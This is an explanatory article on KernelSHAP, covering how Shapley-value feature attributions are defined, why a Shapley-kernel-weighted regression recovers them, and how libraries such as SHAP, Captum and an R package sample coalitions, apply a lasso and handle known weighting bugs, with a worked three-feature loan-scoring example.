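# KernelSHAP and the estimation of Shapley values by weighted least squares

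## What is a Shapley value, and why does it have to be estimated?

KernelSHAP is an algorithm that explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how far, and in which direction, it moved the output. For a model that scores loan applications, the features might be the applicant's income, savings and years in the current job. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the algorithm as part of SHAP, a wider framework for explaining predictions that is also a popular software library. KernelSHAP only needs to run the model on chosen inputs, so it works for a neural network, an ensemble of decision trees or a program nobody can inspect.

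Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to divide the proceeds of joint work. Each added feature doubles the number of steps needed to calculate them exactly, so KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of the model's outputs.

### Features as players

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule that gives every group of players a value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses a company as an example. The players are employees, and the value of a group is the profit on a day when only those people come to work. The total profit when everyone works isn't enough to decide how much of it each employee should get, because someone may add a lot to the profit when working with a particular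 colleague and very little without them.

When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the features are the players in the game. A coalition S is a subset of the d features that is treated as present while the rest are treated as missing. The value function v gives each coalition a number v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. This is the ordinary prediction when every feature is present, and the output without any information about this input when none is (the empty coalition, ∅). Few models accept inputs with missing features, so v is not defined until someone chooses how to fill them in, typically with values from other rows of data.

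The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins. If a feature made the same contribution to every coalition, that contribution would be its obvious share. Interactions spoil this. An interaction of order k is an effect on v that appears only when k particular features are all present, so a feature's contribution depends on who is already there. The Shapley value φ_i deals with the dependence by averaging:

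φ_i = Σ [ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i, and s is the number of features in S. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the factorial weight is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). So φ_i is the feature's average marginal contribution over all d! orders of arrival.

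Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, write the same weight as 1/(d·C(d−1, s)), where C(d−1, s) counts the coalitions of size s that leave out i. Each coalition size therefore gets a total weight of 1/d, so individual coalitions of very small or very large size carry far more weight than those in the middle. With 20 features, the empty coalition has the same weight in φ_i as all 92,378 nine-feature coalitions that leave out i combined.

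The Shapley value is the only attribution rule that satisfies four axioms for every game. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to v(all features) − v(∅). Symmetry gives equal values to two features that make equal contributions to every coalition containing neither of them. The null-player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes v. Linearity requires that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Some texts count three axioms, as Shapley did in *A value for n-person games* (1953). The efficiency condition in those original axioms, which Sobolev's *Shapley value* restates in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, already implies the null-player axiom.

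### A game with three features

Suppose the loan model has three features, A, B and C, and that its output counts points above the score it gives when it knows nothing. The eight coalitions have these values:

| Coalition | ∅ | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 19 |

The prediction to explain is 19. For three features the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two single features and 1/3 for joining the other pair, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) also writes them out. Hence:

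φ_A = (10 − 0)/3 + (20 − 4)/6 + (12 − 2)/6 + (19 − 6)/3 = 12

φ_B = (4 − 0)/3 + (20 − 10)/6 + (6 − 2)/6 + (19 − 12)/3 = 6

φ_C = (2 − 0)/3 + (12 − 10)/6 + (6 − 4)/6 + (19 − 20)/3 = 1

The three Shapley values sum to 19, as efficiency requires. None of them equals the feature's value on its own (10, 4 and 2), because the features interact. A and B together reach 20, which is 6 more than 10 + 4, so the pair has an interaction effect of +6. A with C gives 12 and B with C gives 6, exactly the sums of their separate values, so those pairs have no interaction effect. The effects so far add up to 10 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 22, but v(ABC) is only 19, so the three features jointly have an interaction effect of −3. As a result, C adds 2 points to the empty coalition, to A alone or to B alone, but takes 1 point away when A and B are both present.

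Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) interprets a coalition's dividend as the value that interaction among its members creates, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the recursive rule used above, which subtracts from v(S) the dividends of every smaller coalition inside S. Both papers also state that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the coalition's members. A therefore gets its own 10, half of the 6 and a third of the −3, or 10 + 3 − 1 = 12. B gets 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, and C gets 2 − 1 = 1.

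The equal split also explains why only one formula satisfies the axioms, by a standard argument that Sarpong and Commey retell. Suppose a game has value 1 whenever all members of some group T are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change the value, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable and must share the 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such simple games, with the dividends as weights, so by linearity each feature's Shapley value must be the same weighted sum of its shares in the simple games.

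Shapley values discard much of the information about a game, so different games can have the same values. In a second game, which has no interactions, A always adds 12 points, B adds 6 and C adds 1. Its Shapley values are also (12, 6, 1), but A alone is worth 12 instead of 10, and C never lowers the score.

### What an exact answer costs

The formula for one feature uses the value of v for every coalition of the other features, both with and without that feature. The formulas for all d features use the same values, but there are 2^d of them to compute. Computing v(S) for one coalition S is called a coalition evaluation.

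Evaluating a coalition may take many runs of the model. When a single fixed row (a baseline) supplies the missing values, one run is enough. More often, the missing values come from a set of background rows. The model then runs once for each row, with the present features held at their actual values, and v(S) is the average output. The table assumes 100 background rows, and so 100 runs per coalition, with a model that handles 1,000 runs a second.

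| Features (d) | Coalition evaluations (2^d) | Model calls, 100 background rows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 102,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million | 29 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 107 billion | 3.4 years |

Explaining a single prediction takes this much computation. Hardware a thousand times faster would allow only ten more features in the same time. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features, though the limit depends on how long the model takes to run. Ordinary tabular problems go well past it. Chen and colleagues ran their comparisons on datasets with 10, 79 and 280 features, and 79 features already have 2^79, or about 6 × 10^23, subsets.

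Papers usually state an estimator's budget as m, the number of coalitions it evaluates, rather than the number of model calls. A budget of 1,000 can mean 1,000 model calls or 100,000, depending on how many calls each evaluation takes. Musco and Witter point out that most of the running time typically goes to these evaluations, not to the regression that follows.

Chen and colleagues note that computing exact Shapley values for arbitrary games is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with d. Some kinds of model do allow fast exact computation. In a linear model with fixed background rows, φ_i is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its actual value and its background mean. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly. Models without such a shortcut need estimation.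 Measuring an estimator's error requires knowing the exact values, so both Chen and colleagues and Musco and Witter test their estimators on tree ensembles. Much of the evidence about accuracy therefore comes from models that do not need KernelSHAP.

### Which game, and how accurate an estimate

Someone might doubt an attribution for two reasons. The value function, which defines the game, may represent "missing" features in a way that doesn't suit the purpose, or the reported numbers may not be close to the Shapley values of that game. Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms along the same lines, by how they remove features and how they estimate the resulting Shapley values.

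Sarpong and Commey give a small example of how much the first choice can matter. A model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so its output is 1. If missing inputs are set to 0, neither feature changes the output alone, and the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. If the baseline is instead 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the first feature already equals its baseline and the values are 0 and 1. Both results are exact, so evaluating more coalitions would not reduce the difference, which comes from measuring the same prediction against different baselines. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares several such constructions for a single model.

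The axioms do not help with this choice, because they hold for any game, whether or not it was a sensible one to set up. Research on estimation can proceed without settling the matter. Musco and Witter take v as given, and their method works the same way however the missing features are filled in. If the 100 background rows are a random sample from a larger population, then v(S) is only an estimate of the population average, and evaluating more coalitions does not improve that estimate. Treating those particular rows as part of the game's definition keeps this error separate from the error that comes from evaluating only some of the coalitions.

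### Measuring the error

An estimator that samples at random gives a different answer on each run. The simplest one for Shapley values draws a random order of arrival, adds the features in that order and records what each contributes. The three-feature game has six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 16 | 4 | −1 |
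| B, C, A | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 12 | 6 | 1 |

Bias is the gap between the average of the estimates over repeated runs and the true value. The average over all equally likely orders is (12, 6, 1), which is the true value, so the estimator is unbiased even though no single order gives it. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, which is 5 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, or 12 in total. Averaging k independently drawn orders divides the variance by k.

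An estimator with no variance can still be useless. Suppose a program always splits the 19 points evenly, 6⅓ to each feature. It gives the same answer on every run and satisfies efficiency, but all of its error is bias, so repeated runs will never reveal it. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, use the identity that expected squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

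An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true values as the number of evaluated coalitions grows. The average of k random orders is consistent and the even split is not. Consistency does not require unbiasedness. Multiply the average of k orders by k/(k + 1) and the result is too small in magnitude at every sample size, yet the shortfall vanishes as k grows. (Lundberg and Lee also use the word "consistency" for something unrelated, a property of attributions: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution must not fall.)

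Squared error depends on the units of the output, which makes it awkward to compare across models. Musco and Witter therefore report the relative squared error, the sum of squared errors over all features divided by the sum of the squared true values:

‖φ − φ̃‖² / ‖φ‖²

where φ̃ is the estimate. In the three-feature game the denominator is 144 + 36 + 1 = 181. A single random order has an expected relative squared error of 12/181, about 0.07, and the even split scores about 0.34. Since the errors are squared, a score of 0.01 corresponds to a typical discrepancy of 10% of the overall size of the attributions, not 1%.

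The measure also gives little weight to mistakes about minor features. The estimates (11, 7, 1) and (12, 7, 0) both score 2/181, or about 0.011. The first is slightly off on the two large attributions, but the second gives C a value of 0, which would lead the applicant to think that C played no part in the decision.

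## Why does a weighted regression return Shapley values?

The random-order estimator averages marginal contributions, but the same values can also be found by approximating the value function v with a simpler one. Suppose each feature has a fixed number of points, and a coalition's value is the sum of its members' points. Such a function is additive (Covert and Lee note that game theorists also call it "inessential"). Most value functions, including the one in the loan game with features A, B and C, are not additive, but we can still look for the additive function closest to v. With the right definition of "closest", the points in that function are the Shapley values. KernelSHAP is based on this fact.

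To state it exactly, let x_i be the points of feature i, and let x(S) be the sum of the points of the features in S. As in the loan game, measure every value from the output with no features known, so that v(∅) = 0. The efficiency constraint then requires the x_i to sum to v(all features). Among all additive functions that meet it, the one that minimises

Σ w(s) · [ v(S) − x(S) ]²

has x_i = φ_i for every feature. The sum runs over all coalitions except the empty one and the full one. The weight w(s) is the Shapley kernel, which depends only on the number s of features in S:

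w(s) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, s) · s · (d − s) )

The theorem holds for any v, however strongly the features interact. By itself it does not reduce the computation, because the sum still contains 2^d − 2 coalitions. It is useful in practice because the regression can be fitted to a sample of coalitions, and each evaluated coalition then helps determine all d coefficients at once.

### The loan game as a regression

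With three features the kernel is 1/3 for single features and 1/3 for pairs. All six coalitions count equally, so the weights drop out and the quantity to minimise is

(10 − x_A)² + (4 − x_B)² + (2 − x_C)² + (20 − x_A − x_B)² + (12 − x_A − x_C)² + (6 − x_B − x_C)²

Leave the constraint aside for a moment. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which means that the errors of all coalitions containing A sum to zero, and the same for B and for C. Writing T for x_A + x_B + x_C, this gives three equations:

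2x_A + T = 10 + 20 + 12 = 42

2x_B + T = 4 + 20 + 6 = 30

2x_C + T = 2 + 12 + 6 = 20

Adding them gives 5T = 92, so T = 18.4 and the coefficients are 11.8, 5.8 and 0.8. Their sum is 0.6 less than the 19 points required by the constraint. Imposing the constraint raises each coefficient by 0.2, which gives the Shapley values (12, 6, 1).

| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
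| v | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Additive function | 12 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 13 | 7 |
| Error | −2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

With the constraint, the squared errors sum to 15, compared with 14.4 without it. The errors for the coalitions that contain A now sum to −1 instead of zero, as do the errors for those that contain B and those that contain C. These totals are equal because, if A's were higher than B's, moving a little credit from B to A would improve the fit. Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues prove in *Individual weighted excess and least square values* that the totals are equal for any weights that depend only on coalition size.

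The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions because the kernel's formula divides by zero there. Lundberg and Lee treat both weights as infinite. If the full coalition is added to the loan regression with a finite weight W, each coefficient falls short of its Shapley value by 1/(5 + 9W), which is 0.2 at W = 0, about 0.07 at W = 1 and about 0.001 at W = 100. As W goes to infinity, the error on the full coalition goes to zero, which is the efficiency constraint. An infinite weight on the empty coalition likewise forces the additive function to equal v(∅) there. Lundberg and Lee recommend using the two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting, which in the loan game means replacing x_C with 19 − x_A − x_B.

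### The proof for any number of features

Musco and Witter give a short modern proof that follows the same steps as the example. They describe each coalition by a row of d numbers, 1 for a present feature and 0 for a missing one, and multiply the row by the square root of the coalition's weight. Stacking the rows gives a matrix Z. The entry of ZᵀZ in row i and column j is the total weight of the coalitions that contain both features i and j.

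The weights depend only on size, so no feature is special and ZᵀZ has only two distinct entries: q on the diagonal and p everywhere else. The difference q − p is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j. At size s there are C(d − 2, s − 1) of these, because their other s − 1 members come from the remaining d − 2 features. Writing out the factorials shows that the kernel equals 1/(d · C(d − 2, s − 1)). Each of the d − 1 sizes therefore contributes exactly 1/d to the difference, and

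ZᵀZ = ((d − 1)/d) · I + p · J

where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of all ones. For the loan game this is (2/3)I + (1/3)J, which multiplied by 3 gives the left-hand sides 2x_i + T above.

Now let b_i be the weighted sum of v(S) over the coalitions that contain i, leaving out the full one. Without the constraint, the equation for feature i is

((d − 1)/d) · x_i + p · T = b_i

The constraint fixes T and adds one further unknown (a Lagrange multiplier), which is the same in all d equations. So x_i equals d/(d − 1) times b_i plus a constant that all features share. Since the x_i must sum to v(all features), that constant can take only one value:

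x_i = v(all features)/d + (d/(d − 1)) · (b_i − b̄)

where b̄ is the average of the b_i. Every feature starts from an equal share and moves up or down according to how its coalitions score. In the loan game b_A is 14 and the average is 92/9, so A gets 19/3 + 17/3 = 12.

What remains is to collect the terms. The value v(S) enters b_i with weight w(s) if S contains i, and otherwise not at all. It enters the average b̄ with weight w(s) · s/d, because s of the d features belong to S. Its coefficient in x_i is therefore

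w(s) · (d − s)/(d − 1) = 1/(d · C(d − 1, s − 1)) if S contains i

−w(s) · s/(d − 1) = −1/(d · C(d − 1, s)) if it does not

These are the coefficients in the Shapley formula, which adds v(S) when i joins the other s − 1 members to form S and subtracts v(S) when i joins S. The full coalition has coefficient 1/d in both expressions. The two expressions agree term by term, so x_i = φ_i.

The proof requires that the solution of these equations be the unique minimum. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) shows that the solution is unique whenever q > p ≥ 0, a condition that holds here.

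Lundberg and Lee offer an intuition for why regression is involved. In the last step, the positive coefficients sum to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so a Shapley value is the difference between two weighted means, one over the coalitions with i and one over those without. For A in the loan game, the means are 15 and 3. A mean is a least-squares estimate, because it is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the data, so it was natural to look for weights with which a linear regression would reproduce the difference.

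### Why very small and very large coalitions weigh most

The kernel is symmetric and lowest in the middle:

| Features (d) | Coalition size | Coalitions of that size | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.0036 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.0018 | 0.38 |
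| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 0.36 |

With ten features, the 20 coalitions of size 1 or 9 carry 39% of the total weight, though the regression has 1,022 rows.

The reason has to do with how features compare with one another. Since the constraint fixes the total, the regression only has to determine how much more one feature gets than another. To compare i with j, take a group T of other features and look at v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}). With ten features there is one such comparison when T is empty, one when T contains all eight others, and 70 when T contains four of them. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives

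φ_i − φ_j = (1/(d − 1)) · Σ [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ] / C(d − 2, t)

where t is the size of T. Every size of T has the same say in this average, so the one comparison with T empty counts as much as the 70 in the middle combined. In the loan game, A beats C by 8 points when T is empty and by 14 when T is {B}. The average is 11, which is indeed 12 − 1.

A regression whose weights depend only on coalition size averages the same comparisons, but weights each one in proportion to w(t + 1). It matches the Shapley difference in every game if and only if w(t + 1) is proportional to 1/C(d − 2, t), which defines the Shapley kernel up to a constant factor.

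The last column of the table differs by coalition size, although the Shapley formula gives every size the same total weight, because the kernel accounts for how much coalitions of each size help to tell features apart. With ten features, a coalition of five separates 25 pairs (one feature inside, one outside), while a coalition of one separates 9. Multiplying the kernel's combined weight for each size by the number of pairs that a coalition of that size separates gives 9 every time.

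The weights determine how much each coalition counts in the fit. When there is no time to evaluate every coalition, choosing which ones to evaluate is a separate decision. Musco and Witter base this choice on leverage scores, which measure how much one row can influence a regression.

### The same kernel in different units

Papers print the kernel with different constants in front. The constant has no effect on the solution, since multiplying every weight by the same number multiplies the whole sum of squares by it and leaves the minimum where it was. For four features, the common versions look like this:

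| Form of the weight | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d − 1)/(C(d, s) · s · (d − s)) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1/(C(d, s) · s · (d − s)) | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Scaled to sum to 1 over all coalitions | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| 1/C(d − 2, s − 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Lundberg and Lee use the first form. Musco and Witter drop the factor d − 1, so the coefficient of the identity matrix in their ZᵀZ is 1/d instead of (d − 1)/d. Covert and Lee also use the third form, which makes the kernel a probability distribution from which a program can draw coalitions.

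In their account of the earlier literature, Faigle and Grabisch print the Shapley weight as C(d − 2, s − 1), when it should be the reciprocal, 1/C(d − 2, s − 1). With four features, the printed formula gives weights of 1, 2 and 1 for coalitions of one, two and three features, so pairs get the most weight instead of the least. With three features the mistake makes no difference, because both formulas weight all coalitions equally.

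### From econometrics to LIME

Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published the theorem in *Econometrics of Planning and Efficiency* in 1988, almost thirty years before KernelSHAP. According to Faigle and Grabisch, Charnes and his colleagues solved the constrained problem for all positive weights that depend only on coalition size and obtained the Shapley value as a special case. Dragan, in *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, credits M. Keane with posing and solving the underlying problem in 1968. Keane's version measured each error from the average error. With size-based weights, this gives the same solution because the constraint already fixes the average. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo later studied the solutions for other weights as a family, the "least square values".

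Faigle and Grabisch also prove that every linear attribution rule solves some least-squares problem, so the Shapley value is not unusual in doing so. Some of these problems are useless for computation. For example, minimising the squared distance to a rule's attributions requires already knowing them. The Shapley regression is useful because it uses only the coalition values and a set of weights known in advance.

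Lundberg and Lee reached the same theorem from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 to explain single predictions. LIME switches off parts of an input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and records how the model's output changes. Like the Shapley regression, it then fits a weighted linear model to the results. It gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original and penalizes complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights, error measure and penalty would make LIME's coefficients equal the Shapley values, and found that the Shapley kernel, squared error and no penalty would. They note in a footnote that they discovered the parallel with the 1988 result while preparing the manuscript.

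LIME's weights are heuristic and in general do not give Shapley values. They favour coalitions close to the original input, which have few missing features. Suppose that in the loan game, pairs get three times the weight of single features. Even with the efficiency constraint imposed, the regression returns (12.5, 6.5, 0). C gets no credit, although it adds 2 points in three of the four coalitions it can join. The Shapley kernel is not "local" in LIME's sense, since it gives a coalition with one feature present the same weight as a coalition with one feature missing.

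### Exact coefficients from a poor fit

The theorem identifies the best additive function, but that function may still describe v badly. In an example from Lundberg and Lee's user study, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, so the corresponding additive function gives a fever alone a score of 1 instead of 5. The calculation is correct, but the symptoms interact so strongly that no additive function with a total of 2 could match both single-symptom scores.

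The fitted function is therefore a poor substitute for the model. For example, it does not reliably predict the output for a patient with one symptom. Its coefficients also differ from the slopes of an ordinary regression on the data. If A is income, φ_A = 12 compares knowing this applicant's income with not knowing it, and does not measure the effect of earning another thousand dollars.

Musco and Witter measure the misfit with a ratio they call γ. It divides the weighted squared error of the best additive function by the weighted sum of squares that the Shapley values account for beyond an equal split. An additive game with unequal Shapley values has γ = 0, and the loan game has γ of about 0.12. They computed γ for 100 predictions on each of four datasets small enough to evaluate every coalition:

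| Dataset | Features | Lower quartile of γ | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| California | 8 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

A γ of 0.40 means the additive function misses 29% of the weighted variation around an equal split. The model was the same for every prediction within a dataset, so the wide range for Iris comes entirely from the choice of input. The additive function fits almost perfectly for some flowers but misses at least half of the variation for others.

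Despite the misfit, the regression's coefficients equal the Shapley values if it includes every coalition, but they can differ if it includes only some. Suppose that, besides the empty and full coalitions, a program evaluates only A and B in the loan game. The constrained fit is then (10, 4, 5). If it evaluates AC and BC instead, the fit is (13, 7, −1). Each fit matches its own data exactly, but neither gives the Shapley values, (12, 6, 1). In the additive game with the same Shapley values, either pair of evaluations would have been enough to recover them exactly.

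## How does the KernelSHAP algorithm work, step by step?

KernelSHAP draws m coalitions at random, with probabilities set by the Shapley kernel. It evaluates v for each of them and for the empty and full coalitions, then solves the constrained least-squares problem on the results. When it uses only a few coalitions, the estimates depend on which ones it draws. Software packages share this outline but differ in how many coalitions they draw, how they treat repeats and what they do with small coefficients, and these differences can change the reported attributions.

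### Drawing and evaluating coalitions

The program draws each coalition in two stages, which avoids listing all 2^d − 2 coalitions and their weights, as Olsen and Jullum explain in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2025). It first draws a size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), because the C(d, s) coalitions of size s have a combined kernel weight of (d − 1)/(s(d − s)). It then picks s of the d features at random. With ten features, 39% of draws have size 1 or 9, 22% have size 2 or 8, and 7% have size 5. For each coalition drawn, the program computes the coalition's value v by averaging the model's output over the background rows.

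### Solving the regression

Write each drawn coalition as a column z of ones and zeros, as in the proof of the theorem. Covert and Lee summarise the sample in a matrix and a vector:

Â = (1/m) · Σ z zᵀ

b̂ = (1/m) · Σ z · [v(z) − v(∅)]

Both sums run over the m draws. The entry of Â in row i and column j is the fraction of draws that contain both features, and entry i of b̂ adds up the values of the draws that contain i, divided by m. With Δ for v(all features) − v(∅) and **1** for a column of ones, the estimate is

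φ̂ = Â⁻¹ · ( b̂ − **1** · (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹b̂ − Δ) / (**1**ᵀÂ⁻¹**1**) )

The product Â⁻¹b̂ gives the regression coefficients without the efficiency constraint. The fraction measures how far their sum is from the required total, and the formula uses it to correct them.

Suppose a program draws A, B, AB and AC in the loan game. The factor 1/4 cancels, and the equations without the constraint are

3x_A + x_B + x_C = 42

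x_A + 2x_B = 24

x_A + x_C = 12

Their solution is (12, 6, 0), which sums to 18, one short of 19. With all six coalitions, the shortfall was split equally among the features. Here A loses 0.2, B gains 0.4 and C gains 0.8. C gains the most because it appears in only one draw, so changing its coefficient worsens the fit least. The estimate is (11.8, 6.4, 0.8), against exact values of (12, 6, 1).

The formula works only if Â is invertible, which requires at least d different coalitions. Â depends on the sampled coalitions but not on the prediction, so a program that explains many predictions can sample one set of coalitions and invert Â once. It still has to evaluate v for each prediction.

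### The kernel counts once

Covert and Lee's formula gives every draw the same weight, although the theorem calls for Shapley kernel weights, because the coalitions are already sampled with probability proportional to the kernel. A coalition's expected influence on the fit is its expected number of appearances multiplied by its weight in the regression, and this product has to be proportional to w(s).

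A program could also draw all coalitions with equal probability and use the kernel as the regression weight. That would also be correct, but inefficient. With ten features, only 2% of the draws would be coalitions of size 1 or 9, even though those coalitions carry 39% of the weight.

Using the kernel both to sample coalitions and to weight them in the regression squares it. With four features, each single feature or triple then gets four times the weight of a pair, instead of twice. For example, a game with features A, B, C and D might be worth 12 points when A, B and C are all present, and 0 otherwise. D never matters, so the Shapley values are (4, 4, 4, 0). With the squared kernel, the regression converges to (4.2, 4.2, 4.2, −0.6), and sampling more coalitions does not correct the error.

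Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, draws coalition sizes with probabilities set by the kernel and gives every randomly drawn coalition a weight of 1. It enforces the constraints approximately, by giving the empty and full coalitions a weight of 1,000,000. In the loan game, that weight would leave each coefficient off by about a ten-millionth of a point.

A similar error remained for years in an R package. As of May 2024, the source file *utils kernelshap* draws a coalition size with probability proportional to w(s), without multiplying by the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, this puts 84% of the draws at sizes 1 and 9, when the correct share is 39%. The change log from ModelOriented (2025), the group that hosts the package, lists a fix to the kernel weights in version 0.9.0 of July 2025. The log doesn't identify the faulty line, but it is very likely this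 one. The log's notes for a 2022 release also say that "at least 75%" of draws fall at the two extreme sizes, which is the minimum under the faulty weights and far too high for the correct kernel.

According to the change log, the differences were typically very small, and models with interactions of order up to two were unaffected. For these models, the regression gives the right answer with any weights that depend only on coalition size and are equal for sizes s and d − s. When the regression compares two features using such weights, each other feature is present in comparisons that carry exactly half the total weight, and no other property of the weights affects the result if interactions are at most pairwise. A test on such a model would therefore not have revealed the bug.

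### Listing the smallest and largest coalitions

Sampling coalitions at random produces repeats, which add no new information about v. With ten features, an average of 39 in every 100 draws are coalitions of size 1 or 9. There are 20 such coalitions, and these draws cover only about 17 of them, so the other 22 or so draws are repeats.

The Python library avoids many of these repeats by evaluating every coalition of a given size when its budget allows. The default budget is 2d + 2048 coalitions, according to the SHAP documentation. The same rule appears in Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, which documents a wrapper around the library, and in the documentation for RAPIDS, which has a GPU version. With eleven or fewer features, the default budget covers every coalition. For eleven features, there are 2,046 coalitions and the budget is 2,070.

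For larger problems the library works inwards from the extremes. Olsen and Jullum, who studied the code of version 0.46, found that it includes all coalitions of sizes s and d − s once the remaining budget is large enough that random draws would be expected to hit each of them at least once. They illustrate the rule with ten features and a budget of 100:

1. A single-feature coalition has a probability of 0.0196 per draw, so about 51 draws are enough to expect one hit. The budget exceeds that, and the program includes all 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9.
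2. Among the remaining sizes, a particular pair has a probability of 0.00404. It would take about 248 draws to expect a hit, but only 80 are left.
3. The program spends the 80 on random coalitions of sizes 2 to 8.

The 20 listed coalitions keep their kernel weights. The program divides the remaining 61% of the total weight among the sampled coalitions in proportion to how often it drew each one.

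With 20 features and the default budget of 2,088, the same rule lists the 420 coalitions of sizes 1, 2, 18 and 19, which carry 45% of the kernel weight. The other 1,668 evaluations go to random coalitions of sizes 3 to 17. With 100 background rows, the explanation takes 208,800 model calls, or about three and a half minutes at 1,000 calls a second. Computing exact values at the same speed would take 29 hours.

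The library also evaluates the complement of each coalition it draws, which usually makes the estimates less variable. Olsen and Jullum found that when d is even, it does not pair coalitions that contain exactly half the features. They could not tell whether this was deliberate. They also found that the program stops sampling after drawing four times as many coalitions as it still needs, so it can end with fewer distinct coalitions than the user asked for. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.52.0 in May 2026, and newer code may differ on these points.

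### Why the default output has so many zeros

The SHAP library usually discards some features before its final fit. It first runs a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. It then refits the regression without the penalty, using only the features with nonzero coefficients. Statisticians call this two-step procedure a debiased lasso.

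Before version 0.47.0, the lasso ran by default only if the library had evaluated less than 20% of all coalitions, and AIC, a statistical criterion, determined how many features to keep. The default now keeps the top ten features, however many the model has. On a dataset with 79 features, such as the one Chen and colleagues used, at least 69 attributions will be zero. With eleven features, the library evaluates every coalition and could report exact Shapley values, but the default still removes one feature.

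A zero in the default output therefore doesn't show that a feature had no effect. The remaining attributions also change, because they still have to sum to the same total. If the lasso removed C from the loan game, a refit on all six coalitions would give (12.5, 6.5, 0), with C's point split between A and B. Someone who needs small attributions, for example to check that a model ignores a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, should switch the lasso off. According to Seldon's documentation, setting `l1_reg` to 0 or False does this.

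The lasso helps when few features matter, because it leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. Lundberg and Lee used it in an experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced KernelSHAP. They explained one input for each of two decision trees. The first tree used all 10 of its features, and the second used only 3 of its 100. For one feature in each tree, they plotted estimates from KernelSHAP, LIME and Shapley sampling against the number of model evaluations. Shapley sampling is an older method that estimates each feature's Shapley value separately from random marginal contributions. They repeated each estimate 200 times and showed the 10th and 90th percentiles.

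KernelSHAP came close to the true value with fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling, and LIME's values could differ markedly from the Shapley values. The experiment showed that the regression could be efficient, but results for two features in two trees are weak evidence of how large the advantage is in general. The 100-feature tree also suited the lasso unusually well, because 97 of the attributions were zero.

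### Noise from counting repeats

When a program draws the same coalition three times, it needs to evaluate v only once. The standard procedure then keeps one row for that coalition with a weight of 3, which is equivalent to keeping three identical rows. This is correct on average, but Olsen and Jullum point out that the counts are random. With ten features and 100 draws, each single-feature coalition should turn up about twice, but one may turn up four times and another once, even though the kernel gives them equal weight.

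Suppose seven draws in the loan game hit all six coalitions, with A drawn twice. The program then has every value in the game and could compute the Shapley values exactly. But the regression weighted by the counts returns (11.5, 6.25, 1.25) instead of (12, 6, 1), only because A was drawn one extra time.

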